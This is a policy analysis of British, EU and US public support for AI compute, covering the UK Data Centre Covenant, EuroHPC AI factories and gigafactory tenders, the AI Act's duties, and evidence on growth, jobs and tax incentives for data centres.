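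American companies are also part of the science program. In December 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, agreed to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 and give British scientists priority access to some of its models. In October 2026, the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

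The companies' promised credits have a stated value of up to twice the public money for the lab but, like the companies' contributions to Genesis, probably cost much less to provide. They also can't pay for biologists, sequencing machines or samples, which a laboratory that tracks diseases will need as much as it needs AI.

### What developers, researchers and companies have to accept

The growth-zone policy of November 2025 mostly described what developers would receive. Britain added stricter terms on October 28, 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests that all data centers are "encouraged" to meet and that "strategic" data centers must meet to qualify for extra government help.

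| Test | What the government expects | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cover the energy costs the data center creates; make credible commitments for the capacity it requests | Siting |
| Community | Agree a plan for substantial local investment | Siting |
| Environment | Limit water use, reuse heat where practical and report energy and water use each year | Siting |
| Jobs and suppliers | Fund apprenticeships; favor British suppliers and help develop British AI chips | Mostly siting |
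| Security | Provide secure compute for public services; work with the National Cyber Security Centre; join government exercises | Security |

In return, the government offers strategic data centers reserved grid capacity, help finding sites with spare power before 2030, and connection contracts that other data centers agree to transfer. A few projects could also run temporary power plants on site, under tight controls, until the grid is ready. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) found no penalty for a data center that misses a test and no specified amount for the local investment.

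The British government may not need a formal penalty, because a developer that fails the tests can lose its priority for power, and a delay of several years would cost it far more than most fines. This gives the government more leverage than the White House had over Stargate. But the leverage depends on which projects count as "strategic", a term HM Treasury has yet to define.

Some of the tests are also fairly easy to pass. New data centers should have a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.3 or lower, meaning the whole facility uses at most 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. By Epoch AI's figures, large AI data centers typically use 1.2 to 1.5 times as much, so many would pass without changing their designs. The requirement to cover any energy costs could be much harder to meet if regulators count the effect on electricity prices as well as the cost of new lines.

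HM Treasury estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data-center capacity by 2030, but doesn't specify whether this means whole facilities or only computing equipment. Such a large target could tempt ministers to be lenient with developers, because if only a few are ready to build, refusing one would make the target harder to reach.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had yet to pass in late November 2026, would also bring data centers under national cybersecurity rules, whether or not they get government help, and make their operators report serious attacks within 24 hours. PublicTechnology's *Budget 2025* (2025) reported that DSIT and the communications regulator Ofcom would oversee the operators. The rules would protect the machines and data inside a data center, but they wouldn't require anyone to examine what a model can do.

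Neither the growth-zone policy nor the covenant's five tests include a model-safety condition. The covenant mentions the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as an example of Britain's strengths. An operator could therefore qualify for priority power without letting the institute test any model in its data center.

DSIT's description of the AI Research Resource also mentions no model-safety condition for users. The government could easily add one, because it controls the machines and provides time on them for free. Officials could ask for an evaluation before anyone uses thousands of processors to train a powerful biology model, and exempt projects that pose little danger, such as a model that classifies galaxies. For now, the institute's role in public computing is mainly research. It is working with DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre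 on more secure AI computers.

The government's memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025) all refer to cooperation with UK AISI. Because they are voluntary, the institute can work with the companies under them but can't require a test. They do little to bind either side. For example, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main infrastructure project in Britain, while the rest of its cooperation with the government continued.

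### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister by September 2026, sounded much more worried about frontier AI. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement requiring developers to disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

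The speech did not change the terms of the growth zones, public computers or science programs. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, but he made neither a condition of public support. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The standards could influence the additional criteria that HM Treasury has promised for strategic data centers, although neither announcement links the two.

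In the October Budget, the government gave UK AISI an extra £120 million for testing, which will let the institute examine more models, provided their developers cooperate. Burnham has refused to pause data center construction. His growth minister said in November that it would continue because data centers were "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

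## The European Union: AI factories, gigafactories and RAISE

The European Union, like Britain, buys public computers and lets researchers and small companies use them. It also wants private companies to build AI gigafactories, and promises to buy computing time there once they open. Both efforts are part of the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which also covers data, talent, AI adoption and trustworthy AI. By December 2026 the public computing centers, called AI factories, were operating or under construction in 16 countries, but the EU had not yet chosen anyone to build a gigafactory.

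### What the €200 billion consisted of

On February 11, 2025, two months before the plan, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at an AI summit in Paris to "mobilise" €200 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). In EU usage, mobilized money includes expected private investment as well as public funds.

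Most of the total was private from the start. *AI Continent Action Plan*, a timeline by the digital policy think tank Open Future, lists a €50 billion "top-up" through InvestAI, including €20 billion for the first four or five gigafactories. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and companies, pledged the other €150 billion. The €50 billion was a target for combined public and private investment, and the Commission planned to take its initial share from existing EU programs.

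The meaning of the €20 billion figure has since changed. In February 2025 the Commission called it "a new European fund". Its later questions and answers on the action plan described a facility, to be developed with the European Investment Bank Group, that would attract €20 billion of investment. By July 2026, when bidding opened, €20 billion was the amount private investors were supposed to add to public money.

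| Money for gigafactories | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Available in the EU budget that ends in 2027 |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Required, but some governments were still approving their budgets |
| EU, second phase | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Member states, second phase | About €4 billion | Depends on the EU's share and national budgets |
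| Private investors | More than €20 billion | Expected |

The first two rows come to about €2 billion, or 7% of the €30 billion that the Commission advertised.

### How an AI factory works

One or more countries propose a site for an AI factory, usually at a national supercomputing center. If EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, accepts the proposal, the EU and the participating governments share the cost. The center installs or upgrades a supercomputer and hires specialists to help people use it. EuroHPC picked seven groups in December 2024 and six in March 2025, according to Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for kunstig intelligens i Europa*, and later raised the total to 19. Thirteen "antennas" give users in other regions access to a factory's supercomputer.

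EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a briefing for bidders, puts the investment in AI factories at €2.6 billion, or about €137 million each. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* fact page lists a budget of €10 billion for 2021–2027, which probably includes much of the wider supercomputer program.

Users apply for computing time through calls, and start-ups and smaller firms also get free, customized support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

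The factory at Jülich in western Germany has the most powerful of these machines, JUPITER. EuroHPC covered half of its cost of roughly €500 million, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), it came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Most private AI sites are not in that ranking, and one private site, Colossus 2, is about 61 times larger than JUPITER.

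A start-up that makes software for reading medical scans might want to train a model on 500 of JUPITER's chips for 30 days. It would use 360,000 chip-hours, or about 2% of the machine for a month. At an illustrative market price of €2 per chip-hour, this would cost €720,000, which is a lot for a young company to spend on an experiment. At an AI factory, the start-up would apply, wait for a decision, adapt its code with the staff's help and train the model within its allotted hours. It would then probably need another provider to run the model for paying customers, since AI factories are meant mainly for training and fine-tuning.

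EuroHPC ordered JUPITER in 2023, so the machine did not depend on the action plan. The plan added help for companies to use it, and that help may still be very useful to firms that had never used a supercomputer.

Official counts also make the program look more finished than it is. The Commission's one-year progress note, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, describes 19 factories as "deployed", but EuroHPC wrote in July 2026 that it was overseeing their "implementation". The same press release counted Alice Recoque, a French machine, among the supercomputers already in place, but EuroHPC said in its November statement that it expected the machine in 2027.

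### From factory to gigafactory

A gigafactory is a private business with public customers. A consortium of companies and investors builds it, owns it and pays to run it. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the program into medium and large sites.

| | AI factory | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| H100-equivalents | About 24,000 at the largest | At least 25,000, then 75,000 | At least 40,000, then 100,000 |
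| Minimum final power for computing | None common to all | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| What the public buys | The machine | Time on the machine | Time on the machine |
| EU money per site | Varies | €100 million, then up to €400 million | €200 million, then up to €800 million |

The power figures are for "IT load", which normally means computing equipment alone, but EuroHPC's definition also mentions the supporting cooling and electrical systems.

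The seven sites would more than double the EU's AI compute, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. At the minimum size, the seven would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 41% of what Colossus 2 had in late 2026. The committed money covers only the first phase, which has a combined minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of Colossus 2. Consortia may build more, but they get no extra EU money above the ceilings.

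An amendment to EuroHPC's regulation, in force since January 20, 2026, gave it the legal power it needed to take on gigafactories. The amendment let the EU either contribute to the cost of the equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. In early guidance, EuroHPC JU told consortia that they could choose between the two, but the final tender offers only the purchase, so the consortium must raise all the construction money itself.

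### What the public gets for its money

The EU's purchase can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and member states must contribute at least as much as the EU. If the consortium behind a large site spends €1.5 billion on equipment in the first phase, 17% would be €255 million, but the EU's limit for that phase is €200 million. With an equal national contribution, the public pays €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. Payments start only after the site passes a technical audit, so taxpayers lose little if the consortium never finishes. The consortium has to cover the other €1.1 billion of equipment, the buildings and the running costs from other customers.

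The 17% limit also makes the advertised ceilings hard to reach. To collect the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would need nearly €5.9 billion of computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. If a site cost €5 billion and spent it all on equipment, the EU would pay no more than €850 million. The EU's total share will therefore probably fall short of €5 billion unless the large sites cost considerably more than the estimate.

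The public authorities will buy a package of services. At large sites, 60% of the authorities' first-phase time is for development tools and direct access to the hardware, and 40% is for ready-made services, such as models that a hospital or ministry can use without its own AI team. Medium sites split the time equally between the two.

This arrangement is less suited to training a frontier model. If a public authority needs an undivided block of chips for a very large training run, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it. Commercial customers will use the same machine, so a European laboratory that depends on the public share might have to wait.

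### The bids

An informal call for gigafactory proposals in 2025 drew 77, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission then planned up to five gigafactories and now plans up to seven. EuroHPC had expected to open the binding bidding process in February 2026 or later, and opened it on July 30, with a deadline of November 12. Eighteen member states agreed to buy computing time jointly with the EU.

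Portugal is backing a site at Sines, a deep-water port with undersea data cables and a good power supply. Its government would pay up to €200 million for computing time, and EuroHPC would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The €200 million maximum equals the national share that a large site needs for its first phase.

In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because three weeks remained and bidders for complicated contracts often file in the last few days. But some of the program's matching funds were evidently not ready. On November 5, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, to give governments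 time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

Bidding for large sites closed on December 3. EuroHPC's June schedule allowed about seven weeks to check and rank the bids, which would put the first awards in early 2027 and decisions on medium sites no earlier than late March. The winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites. If they take the full 18 months, the first phase will start in the second half of 2028. If the size of the world's leading AI site doubles every nine months, it will be more than four times as large by then as it is now.

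The winning consortia may also never have built anything on this scale. Under the criteria EuroHPC presented in June, a consortium needs average yearly turnover above €200 million and must have built at least one AI site with an IT load of 5 MW or more in the previous three years. A medium gigafactory must eventually reach 24 times that minimum load. A stricter rule would have shut out many European companies, though it would have lowered the risk of an expensive failure.

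### Doubts about customers, chips and cost

Public funding will cover at most about a third of the equipment cost, so each gigafactory needs other large customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that these customers will probably include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. The Commission's research on the European market supports this. Data-center operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner.

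Open Future also questions whether European companies, researchers and public bodies will need machines of this size. Many may be content to adapt an existing model, which takes far less compute. Demand is hard to establish before the centers exist, but the consortia will have to persuade lenders that there will be enough of it.

In March 2026 two German AI organizations urged EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant or controlling position (KI Bundesverband, 2026). One of them represents AI companies, some of which might gain from the exclusion. EuroHPC accepted part of the request. The lead company must be under European control, but a foreign cloud company may join the consortium or rent much of the capacity. Bidders must present a time-bound strategy for winning more European customers. This arrangement is a reasonable way to fill a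 new site, but it may be less effective later, since a cloud company that has rented half the site on a long contract won't give up its capacity to a European start-up.

The chips will be American too, as Stan noted. The Commission has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but BTW Media points out that these are neither orders nor guarantees of delivery. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase and expects European-controlled software within four years of opening. The software goal looks more realistic, because much of the software can build on existing open-source programs.

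EuroHPC told bidders in its June briefing that they would have to comply with any limits the United States places on its advanced AI processors. Yet the tender calls for the sites to be "immune" from interference under foreign law. A consortium can keep its data out of reach of foreign courts, but it can't easily run a gigafactory on American chips if the US government, which controls their export, objects.

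Bidders also face a lot of paperwork. The tender specifications run to more than 130 pages, and a company must, among other things, notify EuroHPC of foreign financial contributions of €4 million or more per non-EU country over the past three years. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told a Portuguese newspaper that bureaucracy was what worried German investors about Sines.

The Commission defends the expense by arguing that Europe needs the computing power. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity", according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. Her argument addresses whether Europe needs more compute, but it doesn't show that seven new sites are better value than more time on existing commercial machines, which Britain has chosen for part of its expansion.

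### France's €109 billion

The largest national effort, France's, relies even more on private money. On the eve of the February 2025 summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in the country, mostly from companies and foreign funds. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion for a campus of up to 1 GW, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged €20 billion.

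The French state mainly offered land and electricity. It had identified 35 sites where it would speed up planning procedures and grid connections. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and normally generates more than it uses, so it could offer developers spare electricity, which Britain and much of the United States are short of.

One of the first specific projects was a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, planned to open in 2028. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that also invested in Stargate, announced it in May 2025 with the French public bank Bpifrance, the AI developer Mistral and Nvidia. If 1.4 GW is for the whole facility, the campus would cost about €36 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, or a third of Macron's €109 billion total. At that rate, the full amount would pay for a little over 4 GW.

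Companies can withdraw these pledges, just as OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Some of the money may also be included in the €150 billion of private pledges behind InvestAI, so adding the two figures could count it twice. The fast-track sites, with their early grid connections, are the part of the announcement most likely to have changed what investors did.

### RAISE and AI for science

In October 2025 the Commission published the European Strategy for AI in Science, and on November 3 it launched the strategy's main pilot, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), in Copenhagen. RAISE grew out of von der Leyen's earlier proposal for a European AI research council. It is a virtual institute that links existing research groups, data, computers and funding, with no central laboratory.

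The pilot started with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, about 40% of what the US Energy Department offered in its first large Genesis call. It has two strands, one for research that improves AI itself and one for the use of AI in other sciences. Of the €107 million, €58 million was for doctoral training and "networks of excellence", which connect groups working in related fields. The early emphasis on people makes sense for a small budget, because €107 million would cover only about a fifth of the cost of another JUPITER supercomputer.

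The strategy set aside much more, €600 million, for researchers' access to compute, including dedicated access to gigafactories for scientists and start-ups. This part of the plan can't be fully delivered until a gigafactory opens, but scientists can use the AI factories in the meantime. The €600 million probably overlaps with the EU's first €1 billion for gigafactories, since Horizon Europe is one of the programs that fund EuroHPC.

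The Commission also aimed to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. As with Genesis, some of that increase could be taken from other research if the program's total budget does not grow.

### The terms of support and the AI Act

The EU is the only one of the three governments with a broad law on AI models, the AI Act. Duties under the Act are separate from the conditions of public support. The Act applies to a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy.

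Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, whether it trains in Texas or at Sines and whether or not it uses public compute.

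The public machines are big enough for these rules to matter. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 40,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum for a large gigafactory's first phase, would reach the threshold in about a week, and JUPITER would reach it in 12 days.

The gigafactory program adds terms of its own.

| Subject | What the consortium must accept | Type |
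|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The lead company is under EU control, and the sites are in the EU | Security |
| Data | Data from core operations stays in the EU under a member state's jurisdiction | Security |
| Users | The operator screens everyone who uses the site | Security |
| Sensitive work | Stronger cybersecurity and physical protection | Security |
| Chips | No transfer of processors elsewhere without EuroHPC's consent (June briefing) | Security |
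| Energy and water | Enough power for each phase, and efficient use of energy and water | Siting |
| AI law | The project complies with the AI Act | Existing legal duty |

User screening is probably the strongest of these. It covers the whole site, including capacity that an American cloud company rents and resells to its own customers. A public governance body, with members from the Commission and the funding governments, must approve any access by non-EU entities that might threaten European security. In June EuroHPC told bidders that users could come "only from like-minded countries". The July tender seems looser, since it describes the sites as open to a global user base, subject to screening.

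The data rule has a larger gap. Big commercial customers may run their part of the site in their own way, and the services they sell there do not have to meet the EU's conditions on sovereignty and data location. If such a customer rents most of a gigafactory's chips, most of the work done there could be exempt from those conditions.

A user who passes the screening could still train a model with dangerous capabilities. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, says that AI developed in gigafactories will follow European standards on safety and ethics. The tender's clause on the AI Act gives that commitment some force, because a consortium that breaks the law could also put its contract at risk. But the clause covers only the consortium's project, and a customer that trains its own model there is responsible for that model under the AI Act, as it would be anywhere else.

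EuroHPC also wants the sites to offer tools for checking compliance with the AI Act and "guardrails" that filter a model's output. These could help a small company that has no safety staff. But they are part of the ready-made services that the public authorities buy, so a company that rents bare hardware would not automatically get them.

Researchers with Horizon Europe grants, including those in RAISE, must follow European standards of research integrity, such as honesty about methods and results, and the Commission can reduce a grant if they don't. Applicants also have to declare whether their project develops or uses AI and explain how they will handle the ethical issues. Reviewers can ask for changes before the grant is paid, which lets the Commission question a risky project early. But an ethics review relies largely on the applicant's description and can't replace testing the finished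 model.

The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A team could therefore train a powerful biology model on a public supercomputer and use it only in its own laboratory without carrying out the evaluations that the law requires for a commercial chatbot. Requiring tests as a condition of access to the supercomputer would add protection that European law does not provide for such a model.

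## The reasons given for public backing, tested against evidence

The EU could have regulated AI without paying for any computers, because the AI Act covers models that companies train on private machines. European, British and American officials have given four main reasons for public backing: staying ahead of China, creating growth and jobs, keeping control of an essential technology, and speeding up science. The White House makes the case about China most directly, in its July 2025 action plan. Matt Clifford's action plan for DSIT is the fullest official statement on growth and on control. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) is the clearest on science.

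| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Race with China | The country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily. Slow permits and scarce power hold the United States back. | Government should clear the way for builders. |
| Growth and jobs | AI will make workers more productive. Countries that build data centers and adopt AI early will gain most. | Government should attract data centers and promote AI. |
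| Control | AI will be essential to the economy and to security. A few foreign companies supply it, and investors won't fund a rival to them. | Government should pay for domestic computers and back domestic companies. |
| Faster science | Discoveries bring prosperity and security. AI can speed them up, and government already has the laboratories and data. | Government should organize and fund AI for science. |

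### The race with China

The White House plan compares AI with the space race, in a passage that Asia Times quoted. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the plan treats this dominance as a foundation of national security.

The best evidence for the argument is how quickly a lead in computing can shrink. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in 2025 American sites had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and Chinese sites about 15%, a lead of five to one. If China's total doubled every nine months, as the performance of leading systems does, it would reach America's 2025 level in about 21 months. If American construction stopped for a year while China kept growing at that pace, the lead would fall to about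 two to one. But slow federal permits don't come close to stopping construction, because most data centers are on private land and need few of them.

A large lead in computers may also produce a smaller lead in what the models can do. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) put the Chinese developer DeepSeek at about 74% of the frontier score on one index of model intelligence. They noted that models anyone can download came within 2% of the frontier on routine tests. A defender of the race argument can reply that cyberwarfare and weapons research depend on the hardest tasks, where the gap is widest.

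The plan doesn't define what would count as winning at AI or how large a lead would be enough, whereas the space race had a definite goal. Officials therefore can't use the plan to decide when the United States is far enough ahead to spend a few months on testing. Critics of racing add that the pressure to stay ahead makes developers cut corners. Defenders usually reply that China would carry on if American companies slowed down. That is a good reason to seek an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that every American safeguard does more harm than good.

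The race argument also supports strict security. If a lead over China is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a thief who copied a model's weights would capture much of that value without building a data center. Yet Trump's permitting order dropped the terms that would have protected model weights on federal land. The argument is strong for power lines, chips and security but weaker for faster permits, which the administration has mostly used it to justify.

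### Where Britain's growth estimate came from

When the UK government launched its action plan in January 2025, it cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the government valued this gain at up to £47 billion a year, averaged over a decade.

The estimate comes from a short box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024). Marina Tavares used a model of the British economy in which AI takes over some tasks, helps people do others, and may raise productivity more generally. In the cautious scenario, AI mainly helps workers whose jobs it complements. In the optimistic one, it also makes the whole economy more productive. The range was 0.9% to 1.5% a year, and the government quoted the upper figure.

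The 1.5% a year matches the model's optimistic scenario, in which output rises by 16% over ten years. But total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from the same labor and capital, rises by almost 4% in that scenario, or about 0.4% a year. Most of the remaining gain comes from companies investing in more equipment and software, which they have to pay for.

| Estimate for Britain | Rise in output | Rise in total factor productivity |
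|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024, cautious scenario | Almost 10% | Small |
| IMF, 2024, optimistic scenario | 16% | Almost 4% |
| Bellon and colleagues, 2026, after ten years | About 8% | 1.4% |

Most of the 2024 gains come in the first ten years. The IMF was also more careful than the ministers who quoted it. Its July 2024 report on Britain treated a large payoff from AI as a possible bonus on top of its forecast and warned of "high uncertainty". A year later a Treasury minister still gave Parliament the 1.5-point figure, with the condition that Britain embrace AI "fully and safely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025).

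The 2026 estimate of output is half the optimistic one from 2024. Bellon and colleagues assumed that AI cuts the cost of each task it takes over by 27%, that AI keeps getting cheaper, and that the government fixes problems with planning, energy and business finance. If it doesn't, the gain will be smaller. But the 27% could well be too low, because it averages experiments published in 2023, and current models can do far longer and harder work. Across the studies that Bellon and colleagues reviewed, the productivity gain over a decade ranged from below 1% to 35%, so although it is reasonable to expect AI to raise growth, nobody knows by how much.

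Other official figures have similar problems. Clifford's plan says AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, citing a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain. Ministers have since turned to an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, which the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* equates with £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030.

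All these estimates depend on businesses using AI, which they can do without a data center nearby. A law firm in Leeds can send its questions to a computer in Norway. When Bellon and colleagues compared countries, skills explained more of the difference in adoption than computing infrastructure did. In their model, halving the uncertainty about AI regulation would add 1.7 percentage points to British output after ten years. Halving the extra pay that AI specialists command, by training or admitting more of them, would add 1.6 points. Expensive electricity seems to slow adoption, but businesses do not list a shortage of power or data centers among their main barriers. So the productivity estimates support training and clearer rules more than they support AI growth zones. Clifford would reply that data centers also bring jobs, investment and new businesses around them.

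### How many jobs a data center brings

Developers' job forecasts often count more than the people working on the site. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains the standard method, which divides the total into direct jobs in construction and operation, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs that appear when all these workers spend their wages. Analysts estimate the indirect and induced jobs by applying multipliers to the project's spending.

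Such a total can be much larger than the number of people who gain work. The economist Michael Hicks writes in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this method counts gross jobs, which amounts to assuming that every opening at a data center creates a new job for the region. But an electrician may leave a local hospital to work on the data center, and the hospital may struggle to find a replacement.

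A better approach compares places that got a data center with similar places that didn't. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) matched 93 American counties that got one with combinations of other counties where employment had previously followed the same path. Six years after the first large data center opened, private employment was 4–5% higher than in the comparison group, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and wages were about 3% higher.

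Bahar and Wright then enlarged their sample to about 1,500 data centers and compared places that had one with places where a company had announced one and canceled it. The estimated effects were smaller. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, employment rose over ten years by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, but from a low base, so this came to 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2–5%. The two job totals are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered all private employers. Still, the revised comparison is more convincing, because counties that attract data centers tend to be growing faster beforehand, and the canceled sites had also passed the developers' tests for land, power and fiber. Its main weakness is that it rests on only 52 canceled projects, some of which may have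 failed because the local economy was in trouble.

Other studies from 2026 found larger gains. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports that Yue and Zeng found about 3.5% more employment and 5% higher wages in the host county. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found lasting gains in jobs and businesses, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. A 2024 study by Hicks, however, found no measurable effect on total employment in Texas.

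Few people work in data centers, so the disagreement is mostly about how many other jobs follow. Bahar and Wright estimate that a large campus usually employs 50 to 200 people, and OpenAI forecasts 250 permanent jobs per gigawatt at Portsmouth. Bahar and Wright's employment data end in 2024, before most of the largest AI sites opened, and a campus that costs ten times as much as those in the data could have different effects. Still, these studies don't show that permanent employment is a good reason to subsidize a data center.

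Better-off cities and towns gain more from data centers than rural areas do, according to the Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. This weakens the case for governments to send data centers to struggling places, such as the former industrial towns and coastal Scotland that Clifford recommended for growth zones.

### What tax relief buys

At least 35 American states offer tax relief aimed at data centers. Virginia's sales-tax exemption alone cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The value of this tax relief depends on how much data center investment the states would have received without it.

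Brookings reports that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with "hyperscale" data centers, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use. The figure is 62% in counties with "colocation" data centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. A 2% discount probably changes few decisions, because hyperscale developers care much more about power, land and fiber. Incentives are more likely to sway colocation developers, but colocation brings fewer jobs. Stargate's Abilene site doesn't fit either type exactly, since a developer constructed the buildings for one AI company to use.

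Suppose a state gives relief worth $20 million to a hyperscale campus, equal to 2% of the campus's $1 billion cost, and the campus brings 100 lasting jobs. If the campus would have gone elsewhere without the relief, each job costs the state $200,000. If that is true of only one such campus in ten, each additional job costs an average of $2 million.

The stronger local argument for a data center is tax revenue. A hyperscale campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers while needing few schools or roads for its small staff. But tax exemptions give away part of that benefit, and neighboring states competing for the same project may all give away more than they need to. Maine's governor drew that conclusion in 2026, vetoing a moratorium on data centers but signing a law that barred them from state tax incentives.

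### What companies would have built anyway

Companies would have built many AI data centers without the opportunity agenda, as Abilene and the North East of England show. Without government help, a site might have opened later or in another country, but a government can't count the whole project as a result of its support.

The case for public action is strongest where there is a market failure, meaning that people or companies acting in their own interest don't do something that would be worth more than it costs. Three examples recur in the programs.

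Universities can't buy enough compute because they earn little from basic research. If a physicist's method later helps a hundred companies, the university gets almost none of the benefit, so it can't pay the market price for the chips. Public machines such as Isambard-AI provide that compute, and it is fairly easy to see that their users wouldn't otherwise have it, because most had nothing comparable before. Clifford warned, though, that spreading compute thinly among many users would have little impact.

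Shared data is a similar case, because the laboratory that cleans and publishes a dataset pays for work that benefits everyone else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had placed in a public database over several decades. The breakthrough depended on data that no private company would have had much reason to collect and give away.

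Grid planning needs a public authority because a company can't clear speculative projects out of the connection queue by spending more, but a regulator can change the rules. In April 2025 Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, stopped connecting projects in the order they applied and began to favor those that were ready and needed. Bellon and colleagues report that the queue has since shrunk substantially.

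They add a fourth failure, in training. Companies train too few people to work with AI because they may lose trained staff to competitors. Fixing any of the four failures does not require a government to subsidize a frontier developer's data center. The developer already has customers and investors to pay for the building, though it may need the government's help to connect it.

### Control over an essential technology

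Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He argued that the leading companies were so far ahead that investors alone could not be expected to fund a new challenger, especially in the next two or three years. He recommended a more activist approach and cited Japan's industry ministry in the 1960s as a model. The European Commission makes a similar argument for its gigafactories.

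Investors may be reluctant to back a challenger because they expect it to lose, which would not be a market failure. In 2024 British venture capital investors sent 80% of their AI money abroad, mostly to American start-ups, while British AI companies raised only 40% of their funding at home. British investors may be overlooking good local companies, or the best opportunities may have been in California.

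The best evidence for the control argument is an estimate by Bellon and colleagues of what Britain would lose if export restrictions or a supplier's market power raised the price of foreign AI. A 25% price increase would reduce Britain's output gain after five years from 3.3% to 0.5%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. If British companies could switch to a domestic AI model that was 90% as useful, Britain would recover about £40 billion of that each year. With a 40% price increase, switching would recover about £57 billion a year.

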